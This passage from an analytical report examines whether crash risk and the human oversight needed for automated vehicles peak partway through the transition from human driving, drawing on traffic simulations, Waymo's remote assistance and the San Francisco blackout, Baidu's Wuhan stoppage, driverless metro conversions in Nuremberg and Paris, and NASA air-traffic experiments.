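|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3,251 |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 2,637 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 1,675 |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 1,137 |
| 20% | 45% | 35% | 899 |
| 5% | 40% | 55% | 648 |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 398 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% (a quarter Level 3) | 199 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% (all Level 4) | 192 |

As the share of automated cars in the fleets rises, those cars also become more capable. A fleet in which every new car was Level 4 from the start might behave differently.

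The looser cutoff for Levels 3 and 4 does not explain the early part of the fall in conflicts. The 1.5-second cutoff applies to human drivers in every fleet, and they too had fewer conflicts as automation spread. The paper's figures imply that conflicts per human driver following another vehicle were 12% lower in the second fleet than in all-human traffic, 36% lower in the third and 52% lower in the fourth.

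In the half-human fleet, however, a human driver following a highly automated car was about a third more likely to be in a conflict than one following another human driver. A highly automated car following a human driver had only about a sixth as many conflicts as the numbers of the two types would predict. On this scale, where 1 is the fleet's average, mixed pairs average 0.87 across both orders, compared with 1.19 for two human drivers and 0.23 for two highly automated cars. Risk would peak at an intermediate share of automated cars only if mixed pairs were the most dangerous kind, and here they fall between the other two.

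The looser cutoff matters for this ranking. If highly automated cars following human drivers had about five times as many conflicts, mixed encounters would be as dangerous as encounters between two human drivers, and halving the cutoff could hide some of that difference. But Papadoulis and colleagues, in a motorway study that Miqdady and colleagues also review, applied the 1.5-second cutoff to every vehicle and still found that conflicts fell steadily as the automated share rose. Depending on the day of the week, conflicts fell by 12% to 47% when a quarter of vehicles were automated, 50% to 80% when half were, and 90% to 94% when all were.

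### An intersection, a truck experiment and a toll road

Safety violations at a simulated intersection were lowest partway through the shift to automated cars. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) trained a program to control the traffic lights at a four-way intersection. Their measure of safety violations covers running red lights, short times to collision and hard braking. Violations averaged 5,540 with only human drivers, and were 9.3% lower when 20% of cars were automated and 13.0% lower at 40%. At full automation they rose to 5,417, only 2.2% below the average with only human drivers.

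Sekar and Nezamoddini suggest that too much coordination among automated cars might cause the rise at the end, but chance could also explain it. They ran the simulation 20 times at each share, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,570 at the 40% share. The gap between that share and all-human traffic is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance. The experiment doesn't support a peak or firmly establish a dip.

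Chen and colleagues' truck experiment adds evidence from 63 real people, who had 113 rear-end conflicts in a driving simulator, at rates between 2.9 and 3.4 per 100 kilometres. The automated share of traffic had no detectable effect on the rate. Most conflicts happened when a driver closed quickly on a slower vehicle near a ramp, so the longer gaps drivers kept behind trucks during steady driving did not help much. With about 28 conflicts at each automated share, chance alone would typically move a count by about a fifth, so Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

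Their design also can't show the kind of peak that comes from counting mixed meetings. The participant is always human, so the proportion of the participant's encounters that are with machines keeps rising with the automated share, while the proportion of mixed meetings in the whole population falls after the halfway point. If the conflict rate per human driver were constant, the number of conflicts involving human drivers would fall as the number of human drivers fell.

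In simulations of cautious automated cars on Jakarta's Harbour Toll Road, safety and traffic flow changed differently as the automated share rose. *Dynamic Examination of Traffic and Safety Flow* (Ahnan and Yun, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation between the automated share and the number of incidents, especially severe rear-end collisions, which is evidence against a peak in crash risk at intermediate shares. But *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Ahnan and Yun, 2026) reports that the average delay rose from 54 seconds with only human drivers to 91 seconds at a 10% automated share, then fell to 55 seconds at 40% and 20 seconds at full automation. Emissions peaked at a 60% share.

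The share of automated cars at which a road is slowest can therefore differ from the share at which it is most dangerous. The delay figures need some caution, because the 2026 paper assumes a following time of five seconds for human drivers, while Sekar and Nezamoddini use 1.5 seconds. That unrealistic baseline makes it hard to say how much the first automated cars would worsen delays on a real toll road.

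### Caution, communication and adaptation

Simulated results vary widely even under full automation, when automated cars never meet human-driven ones. Full automation removes 94% of conflicts in the Granada simulation but only 2.2% of violations at Sekar and Nezamoddini's intersection. A six-lane freeway study by El-Hansali and colleagues, also reviewed in the Granada paper, found a reduction of 8.6%. Road type accounts for part of this range, but much of it probably comes from how each team programmed its automated cars.

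Delay depends on how cautiously the automated cars drive. In *Comparing Dynamic Traffic Flow Between Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses the same Jakarta toll road, delay with cautious automated cars peaks at 78 seconds when they make up 20% of traffic. With aggressive cars, which keep shorter gaps and accelerate harder, delay falls from 40 seconds in human traffic to 14 seconds at a 90% share. The early peak therefore results from the assumed caution, not from mixing people and machines in general.

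Lyu and colleagues estimated following behaviour from recordings of real vehicles. Automated cars kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 10 metres per second, but shorter ones at 20 and 30. The high-speed recordings may come mainly from highways, so road type could explain part of the reversal. If the pattern holds generally, a single caution setting in a simulation will be wrong for either city traffic or motorways.

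Communication between cars is another common explanation. Lyu's team point out that studies tend to report smoother traffic or higher capacity when they assume connected cars, while measurements of commercial cruise-control systems often show delayed reactions and growing disturbances. In the Granada simulation, all Level 4 cars and 65% of Level 3 cars exchange information with other vehicles. In another study that Miqdady's team review, Xie and colleagues left out communication, used one cutoff for all vehicles, and found that more automation could mean more conflicts.

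Communication can't be the whole explanation. Sekar and Nezamoddini assume perfect communication and find almost no benefit from full automation. Lin's automated cars plan without communicating with one another, yet violations fall sharply once they are the majority. Communication determined whether demand on supervisors of merging cars peaked or rose steadily, but its effect on conflicts appears to depend more on the road and on what the cars do with the information.

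Most simulations also keep human drivers' habits the same whatever the share of automated cars. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, people changed their habits, for example by following more closely when they drove beside tightly spaced automated vehicles or as the share of automated vehicles rose. Chen's own participants did not, perhaps because the automated trucks left fairly long gaps between themselves, so there was no close following to copy.

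Adaptation would have to be strong to create a peak by itself. Suppose that only human drivers cause conflicts, and that each driver's risk grows in proportion to 1 + kp as the automated share p rises. Total conflicts are proportional to (1−p)(1+kp), which has a peak only if k is greater than 1. A driver's risk would therefore have to more than double by the time nearly every other car was automated. With k = 2, conflicts peak at a 25% automated share, 12.5% above the all-human level. In the Granada simulation, each human driver's risk went down, but the model did not include any way for drivers to pick up bad habits.

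Recordings of real traffic suggest that adaptation could either raise or lower crash risk. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined encounters between human drivers and automated cars run by Waymo and Lyft at junctions without traffic lights. The automated cars kept larger safety margins, and people tended to behave more consistently around them than around one another, but the cars' caution could surprise human drivers and create danger. The two companies' cars also differed noticeably, so a simulation with one standard automated driver may not represent either fleet. Such recordings can show how risky encounters between human drivers and automated cars are, but not how total risk changes as the automated share grows.

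### Clusters and the steadying effect

The order of vehicles on the road matters as well as their number. When a car slows, the driver behind may slow slightly more, and the next driver more still. These effects multiply along the line, so if each of 100 cars enlarges the disturbance by about 1.3%, it is roughly 3.5 times as large by the end. Stop-and-go waves can form this way without an accident or a bottleneck.

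In simulated lines of 100 vehicles, Lyu and colleagues found amplification of about this size when automated cars were numerous and clustered together. At 10 metres per second, about one line in twenty amplified a disturbance by a factor of 3.5 or more. At 20 metres per second the corresponding factor was about 1.4, and at 30 it was below 1.05. Speeds rise and fall over roughly a minute or longer in these disturbances, so a short road test might not reveal them. Human drivers placed between automated cars partly interrupted the build-up.

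These results concern traffic flow, and the researchers did not count conflicts. If stronger waves do make crashes more likely, the danger from today's automated cars would be greatest at high shares in slow traffic, not in the middle of the transition. Reserved lanes could increase that danger by putting automated cars one behind another. Clustering may have the opposite effect when the cars are connected. The Granada paper reviews a simulation of connected driver-assistance systems in which Sharma and colleagues found that grouping the equipped cars together improved safety more than raising their share did.

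The same multiplication can work in favour of mixed traffic. Wu, Bayen and Mehta (2018), in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, calculated how many human drivers one automated car can steady. Suppose each human driver multiplies a disturbance by H, which is slightly more than 1, and the automated car multiplies it by R, which is less than 1. After n human drivers and one automated car, the disturbance has changed by a factor of RHⁿ. It does not grow as long as this is at most 1, or equivalently

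n ≤ −log R ÷ log H.

If each human driver enlarges a disturbance by 2% and an automated car cuts it by 28%, one automated car can compensate for 16 human drivers. Both percentages depend on how quickly the speed changes, so the automated car has to offset every kind of disturbance that human drivers amplify. Wu and colleagues also required the automated car to stay a safe distance from the car ahead without falling too far behind. Using a standard model of human driving, they found that one automated car could steady up to 16 human drivers in all traffic conditions, an automated share of about 6%. The car doesn't need to communicate with any other vehicle.

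This mathematical result assumes a single lane, identical human drivers who react without delay, and evenly spaced automated cars. If the automated cars made up 6% of traffic but were scattered at random, more than a third of the gaps between them would contain over 16 human drivers, and a disturbance would have longer to grow before an automated car damped it. Other drivers might also change lanes to fill any space in front of an automated car.

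Even so, the calculation shows that a mixed population can be easier to manage than an all-human one. Steadier traffic gives human drivers fewer sudden slowdowns to react to, and nobody has to supervise those drivers to make it steadier. The benefit depends on programming the automated cars to steady traffic, since those that Lyu's team studied were more prone than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances in most conditions. In the 2026 Jakarta simulation, delays were longest when 10% of the cars were automated, although Wu's controller would already have prevented stop-and-go waves at that share.

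## Waymo's robotaxis and their remote assistants

Waymo's robotaxis share real streets with human drivers, and remote human assistants help them, whereas the supervisors in the merging studies are hypothetical and the cars in the crash simulations have none. Robotaxis are still too small a part of traffic for Waymo's records to show whether oversight demand peaks partway through the transition. But the records give a rough idea of how much help driverless cars need on an ordinary day, and of what happened one evening when a blackout affected hundreds of them.

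### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, a person who answers without driving the car. The question might be whether it is safe to cross an intersection where the traffic lights have failed. The software then decides whether to follow the assistant's advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants do not watch any car continuously. Oversight includes detecting problems, and in this system the car detects most of them. An assistant usually can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect.

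In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The 70 include a US-based team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The ratio happens to be close to the one supervisor per 47 cars calculated for cooperative merging, but the jobs differ because a merging supervisor would take control of the car.

Many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any given moment. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, so if a moving car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

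No newer staffing ratio is available. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 but keeps its exact fleet sizes private. California's regulator publishes some data on how often the cars need help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped a car between July and September, or about four per 100 rides. The figure probably omits brief requests for help, because the regulator counts only stops of at least two minutes.

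Waymo's cars made 4.9 of these stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, although they drove 18% more, so demand for help grew in proportion to driving. In the merging example, help of this kind moved the peak in demand closer to full automation, and enough of it removed the peak. Two quarters of data aren't enough to tell whether the rate would stay the same if most of the surrounding cars were automated too.

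### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistance. All seven refused to say how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how many assistants a fleet needs or judge whether a company has enough.

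The companies' answers show that the assistants' job varies. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, while most of the other companies' assistants only give guidance. Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one.

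Markey's office also compared how long a signal takes to travel one way between a car and an assistant. The averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla supplied no figures. These delays would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but for an assistant who only answers questions, they matter less than the minutes a car may wait for someone to be free. The report has no data on those waits.

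Every company said that its cars would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Remote assistance can prevent mistakes, but it can also introduce ones that the car fails to catch.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

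Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the company reported no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began returning cars to their depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots.

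City records show earlier trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The hotline calls and the cars' own requests go to different Waymo staff, and both groups received more than they could answer. Some of their work fell to firefighters and dispatchers, who were already handling far more emergency calls than usual.

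The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of these incidents blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new rides did not immediately clear the streets. The city considers its count incomplete because staff put their normal duties ahead of record-keeping. It also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself.

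Waymo's filing reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so this is not the number of stranded cars, although some accounts treat it that way. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. A spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car in 62 cases (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

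Waymo had at first refused to release the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but disclosed it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

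### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. An unnecessary question takes only a minute of an assistant's time, which is manageable with a few dozen cars. When hundreds of cars are in the same blackout, they have to wait for answers, so the precaution creates a new danger.

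Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts and can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for confirmation. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes reduce demand for human attention mainly by leaving more decisions to the cars. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals without help, although assistants approved an unknown number of them.

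Waymo also says it can bring in more assistants when demand rises. At the March hearing, its incident response manager could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. From 1 July 2026, state law was due to require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). A rough calculation supports him. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and the suspension of service, they averaged about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had required a one-minute confirmation, only about 20 assistants would have been busy on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. So the requests must have come in large bursts, taken much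 longer than a minute each, or reached the assistants inefficiently.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that inefficiency may have been part of the problem. He has seen companies in the industry use inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to handle. These systems can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

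Smith was also struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant tells the third car in a line that it may go, that car still can't move until the two ahead of it have gone. Assistants have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car as a separate case.

### Why a pool sized for independent requests fails

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each asks a question once every 100 minutes on average, and each answer takes about a minute, so ten assistants are busy on average. If the cars ask independently, 20 assistants are enough to keep the share of requests that have to wait below one in 250. This figure comes from the Erlang C formula, a relative of the Erlang loss formula that applies when calls wait for an answer, as a car does when it stops at a traffic light that has lost power.

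Now suppose a power cut makes 300 of the cars request help at the same moment. This is a correlated failure, in which many automated systems fail or need help at once from one cause. The other 700 cars still send seven requests a minute, which leaves 13 assistants to clear the backlog in 23 minutes. To clear it within two minutes, the company would need 157 assistants.

The table repeats the calculation for larger fleets, assuming that 30% of the cars are affected each time.

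| Cars on the road | Assistants needed for independent requests | Time they need to clear the backlog | Assistants needed to clear it in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 23 minutes | 157 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 30 minutes | 314 |
| 10,000 | 129 | 51 minutes | 1,570 |

As with merging, a larger fleet needs fewer people per car to handle independent requests, which is why the backlog lasts longer in the larger fleets. A company that expanded while keeping its everyday waiting times constant would become less able to handle a blackout, and it couldn't tell this from those waiting times.

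The example exaggerates how suddenly the surge came, because requests in the real blackout built up gradually. But it is too optimistic in assuming that every answer frees a car. If half the answers went to cars stuck behind other robotaxis, the smallest fleet would take 46 minutes to clear its backlog instead of 23.

### A mass stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis got stuck in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars.

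*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The loss triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was, including on major ring roads. Several vehicles behind could not avoid hitting the stationary cars, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) says there were no reports of injuries. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The car's emergency button and telephone brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger.

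More assistants, or a better way of assigning requests to them, could have shortened the queue in San Francisco. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection, extra assistants would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars. Several of the companies that replied to Markey said that their cars are often designed to move to a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach an assistant in time. The Wuhan cars stopped in traffic. Smith says that a car arguably shouldn't count as a Level 4 vehicle, one that needs no driver, if it simply pauses in an active lane while waiting for help, in a way that a human driver would not.

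China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the incident, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again by late July. A draft national standard would require cars to cope by themselves when remote help fails.

### Would full automation have prevented the stoppages?

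The San Francisco blackout can support the claim that mixed populations are harder to oversee. The cars were following a rule made for human drivers, who take turns at a four-way stop by watching one another. If every car had been automated and connected, the cars could have coordinated their turns, and there might have been little for an assistant to confirm. The confirmation rule was also a product of gradual deployment, because Waymo had written it for a much smaller fleet. On this view, the stoppages were a transitional problem that full automation would remove.

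That argument depends on the cars being able to communicate during an emergency. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith thought the power cut might have disabled the wireless networks. Cars that relied on messages to cross an intersection would then have lost both the traffic lights and the messages that replaced them. Pedestrians, cyclists and fire crews would still be on the streets, and some of the cars' questions would be about them.

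The opposite reading is that the city avoided a worse jam because most of its cars had human drivers, who can decide when to go at a dark signal without queuing for permission. If Waymo cars under the same rule had replaced more of those drivers, they would have sent more requests at the same time. San Francisco's transport agency made this point when it asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Koopman similarly said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

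Correlated failures can remove the mid-transition peak. Suppose that everyday encounters between people and machines require 4Mp(1−p) assistants at an automated share p, peaking at M when half the cars are automated. Preparing for a surge requires another Sp assistants, because the number of cars that could need help at once grows with the automated fleet. The total is highest at p = ½ + S/(8M), so if S is at least 4M, the total rises until every car is automated. In the 1,000-car example, preparing for a surge takes nearly seven times as many extra assistants as everyday requests do. A company that staffed for its worst day would therefore need the most assistants at full automation, even if all its everyday requests came from mixed encounters.

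Wuhan is stronger evidence for this second reading than San Francisco is. A lost connection to a server would stop the cars whether people or machines were driving the vehicles around them, and the failure could stop every car in a city if one company ran them all. Dividing the traffic among companies with separate software and networks would limit the damage from any one fault. But in the merging studies, cars needed less supervision when they could all exchange their plans, so separating the companies would mean more supervision on ordinary days.

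Uniformity also makes faults easier to correct. Waymo could use one update to change how all its cars respond to a blackout, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver in a city overnight. After California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026, the company paused freeway driving in every US area where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). However, a central decision can help only once someone has recognised the problem, and on 20 December Waymo did not suspend its service until about 55 minutes after requests surged.

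## Railways and airspace shared by automated and conventional vehicles

A few metro lines have switched from driven to driverless trains, a transition that no city's roads have completed. On Nuremberg's U2 and U3 lines and Line 1 of the Paris Métro, driverless trains shared track with driven ones for between one and two years before replacing them, so the mixed period can be compared with full automation. Air traffic control has not completed such a transition, but in NASA simulations controllers worked with several mixes of aircraft, and researchers could vary the automated part of the traffic.

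Metros are a good setting for mixed traffic. One company runs every train, chooses how many are automated and knows where each one is. Its drivers are employees it can train, unlike the people driving near a robotaxi.

### Nuremberg's U2 and U3

Nuremberg's U3 opened in June 2008 as Germany's first driverless metro line. It shared 3.5 kilometres of track under the city centre with the U2, whose trains still had drivers. The U2 began running driverless trains with passengers on 28 September 2009, and Railway Gazette reported that four of its eight trains were then automatic. The city government dates the U2's full automation to 2 January 2010. The shared stretch therefore had mixed traffic for about a year and a half, and the rest of the U2 had it for three months.

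The train control system had to keep both kinds of train apart on the same track, which limited how closely they could follow one another. According to Siemens' *Fahrerlose Metrolinien weltweit* (2013), the minimum interval was 200 seconds when every train had a driver, 150 seconds in mixed operation and 100 seconds under full automation. The mixed figure, halfway between the other two, is the average to expect if the two kinds alternate and the interval depends only on whether the following train has a driver. On this measure, mixing the trains required no extra spacing beyond what each driven train needed anyway.

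The mixed period was difficult to prepare for. Signalarchiv reported that, under the original contract, the U3 was to open in 2006 and mixed operation was to end in late 2007. In March 2006 Siemens, the main contractor, asked for another 12 to 15 months of development and testing. Baker (2006), in *Germany's automated metro project delayed*, called the system for mixed operation the project's hardest challenge. Railway Technology puts the total delay at two years and attributes it mainly to the automatic train control, which had to allow for driven trains. Neither account separates the work required for mixed running from the work any new driverless line would have needed. After the U3 opened, the conversion finished at the end of 2009, almost exactly when Siemens had said it would.

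During the mixed period, Müller (2009), managing director of the city's transport company, VAG, wrote in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* that two types of operation are "much harder to handle" than one. As evidence, he said that driven U2 trains caused some of the U3's delays. The delays were small, though, since the U3 ran at 99% availability and was more reliable than the conventional trains. He also reported that controllers sometimes had to set a train's route by hand because the software had failed to, until engineers found and fixed the cause.

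Staffing probably did peak during the mixed period. The U2 still had its drivers, and VAG put a service employee on every U3 train to help passengers and deal with faults such as jammed doors. From January 2009, two test drivers also rode on each automatic train on trial on the U2. VAG reinforced its control centre for night tests. But most of these extra people were needed because the technology was new, and a line driverless from the start would have needed many of them too. Some early faults also outlasted the mixed period. In early 2010, when both lines were fully automatic, the sliding steps at the train doors caused delays up to several times a day. By 2013 they caused delays two or three times a month.

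A dispatcher quoted by VAG (2013) said that the control centre had more tasks on the fully automated lines than in conventional operation. During the rush of schoolchildren, for example, dispatchers had trains enter busy stations more slowly and wait longer at the platform, while service staff closed the doors by hand at up to three stations. On a conventional train, the driver would have made many of these decisions.

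The mixed period also permanently changed what the control centre has to watch. Many driverless metros have platform doors that keep people off the track, but Nuremberg's does not, partly because installing them would have disrupted service and partly because drivers could not reliably stop their trains in line with the openings. Instead, when sensors detect someone on the track, they stop approaching trains and alert the control centre, where staff check the cameras.

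### Paris Métro Line 1

Line 1 is the busiest metro line in Paris, with up to 725,000 passengers a day. Its first driverless trains entered service on 3 November 2011. Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on Metro Line 1* reported that eight would run among the driven trains at first, and that more would be added until all 49 were automatic. Community of Metros' *Improving service through automation in Paris* dates full automation to January 2013. The mixed period lasted about 14 months, although researchers who modelled it in *Automatisation intégrale de la ligne 1* had expected two years.

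In *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012), the project director at RATP, the Paris transport operator, described two transitional phases. In the first, every train still had a driver while workers installed platform doors at night. The second mixed driven and driverless trains, which created a new danger because staff still walked on the tracks, mainly around the termini, where driverless trains now moved. RATP reserved certain side tracks for automatic trains and divided the termini into red zones, where movement was prohibited, and green zones, where it was allowed. It kept revising the rules for these zones until the last driven train had gone.

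That work is an example of an oversight task caused by the mix itself. Before automation, there were no driverless trains to surprise someone on the track, and after full automation, no drivers needed to walk there. Maintenance workers still have to enter the tunnels, but an operator can plan for them separately.

At curved stations, a passenger could become trapped between the train and the closed platform doors, a kind of danger the driver watches for on a conventional line. RATP fitted emergency release bars on the track side of the doors and added laser sensors where the gaps were largest. This equipment replaced part of the driver's oversight and is still needed under full automation.

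Better service after the conversion is weak evidence that mixed operation had been the problem. People on the track and blocked train doors had caused 72% of Line 1's delays, and platform doors reduce such incidents whether or not a train has a driver. But even after RATP had experience of mixed operation, its representative Bougeard told ITS International that mixed operation on Line 4, the next line to be converted, was "a really big challenge".

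Neither VAG nor RATP appears to have published how many controllers were on duty, or how often they intervened, before, during and after the mixed period. Their accounts also don't compare incident rates across the three periods. Managers at both companies found the mixed period hard and could identify problems that ended with it, but the evidence from the two metros doesn't show whether total demand for oversight peaked during that period.

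### Air traffic controllers and equipped aircraft

Controllers' workload is easier to measure. Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector and keeps aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict in air traffic control is a predicted breach of these limits, so the controller usually has minutes to act, unlike in the near-crashes counted in road simulations.

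*Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, by Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation from about 2009 in which automation separated only some of the aircraft. Equipped aircraft had a data link through which ground software could send them new routes, and the software resolved conflicts between two equipped aircraft by itself. A controller spoke to unequipped aircraft by radio and had to resolve every conflict that involved one of them.

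Four experienced participants, two working controllers and two operations supervisors, each managed a sector alone in 45-minute runs. During each run, the number of unequipped aircraft rose from about 5 to 20, while the number of equipped aircraft stayed near 0, 15, 30 or 45. Someone beside each participant could turn away unequipped aircraft when the sector became too busy. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for a sector near Kansas City and the second is for one near Indianapolis. Conflicts and separation losses are averages per run.

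| Equipped aircraft | Mixed conflicts | Conflicts between unequipped aircraft | Separation losses | Unequipped aircraft judged safe to manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 17 |
| 15 | 14 / 14 | 10 / 7 | 0.75 / 0 | 16 / 15 |
| 30 | 22 / 26 | 11 / 7 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 13 / 11 |
| 45 | 31 / 45 | 10 / 7 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10 / 9 |

Participants rated their workload significantly higher with 30 or 45 equipped aircraft than with none, while 15 made no detectable difference. With 45, some participants began turning aircraft away after only 22 minutes. The difficulty may have come from mixing or from heavier traffic, because the researchers added equipped aircraft without removing unequipped ones, so every increase in the automated share also made the sector more crowded. They also had no run in which all the aircraft were equipped.

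### The mix or the number of unequipped aircraft

If the mix itself makes the work hard, workload should be highest when both kinds of aircraft are common. If workload depends on the number of unequipped aircraft, it should fall steadily as airlines equip their fleets, provided total traffic stays the same.

The last column of the table shows that when 45 equipped aircraft were added, a controller could safely manage seven or eight fewer unequipped ones. By this rough measure, an equipped aircraft used about a sixth as much of the controller's capacity as an unequipped one. Even in the least favourable step, from 15 to 30 equipped aircraft near Indianapolis, it used only about a quarter as much. Replacing an unequipped aircraft with an equipped one should therefore reduce the load at every stage.

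The conflict counts support the same conclusion. As the number of unequipped aircraft rose evenly from 5 to 20, there were on average about 81 pairs of unequipped aircraft, and 188 mixed pairs for every 15 equipped aircraft. If we divide conflicts by pairs and ignore the aircraft turned away, a mixed pair was about 0.9 times as likely to come into conflict as an unequipped pair near Indianapolis and half as likely near Kansas City. By the earlier reasoning about mixed meetings, the controller's conflict work would peak partway through the transition only if a mixed conflict took at least 14% more attention than an unequipped one near Indianapolis, and more than twice as much near Kansas City.

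Even if a conflict between an equipped and an unequipped aircraft were no more demanding than one between two unequipped aircraft, a controller's workload could still fall slowly at first. With half the aircraft equipped, the controller would have to handle three-quarters of the original conflicts, those involving at least one unequipped aircraft.

Kopardekar and colleagues also found that most of the traffic features that best predicted workload concerned unequipped aircraft, such as how many there were, how close together they flew and what percentage were climbing or descending. Predicted mixed conflicts and the density of equipped aircraft also added to workload, partly because a crowded sector leaves fewer ways to resolve a conflict. The researchers judged that a controller might manage 12 unequipped aircraft among 45 equipped ones, but that the situation could become uncontrollable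 if three of the 12 were changing altitude or off their planned routes.

An earlier NASA experiment came closer to replacing controller-managed aircraft with autonomous ones. In *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace* (2005), Lee, Prevot and colleagues had four controllers run one sector each, with a fifth assisting them. Pilots of autonomous aircraft chose their own routes and had to avoid all other aircraft, while the controllers separated only the managed aircraft. In the first condition, controllers managed all the traffic. In the second, about a quarter of the aircraft were autonomous and total traffic was roughly the same. The third and fourth conditions kept the managed aircraft from the second and added more autonomous ones.

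Controller workload fell between the first and second conditions, then stayed roughly flat. In the busiest sector, the controller's workload barely changed between the second and fourth conditions, even though the peak number of aircraft rose from 26 to 44 and the autonomous share rose from about 30% to about 60%. This is strong evidence that workload does not peak partway through the transition under these rules.

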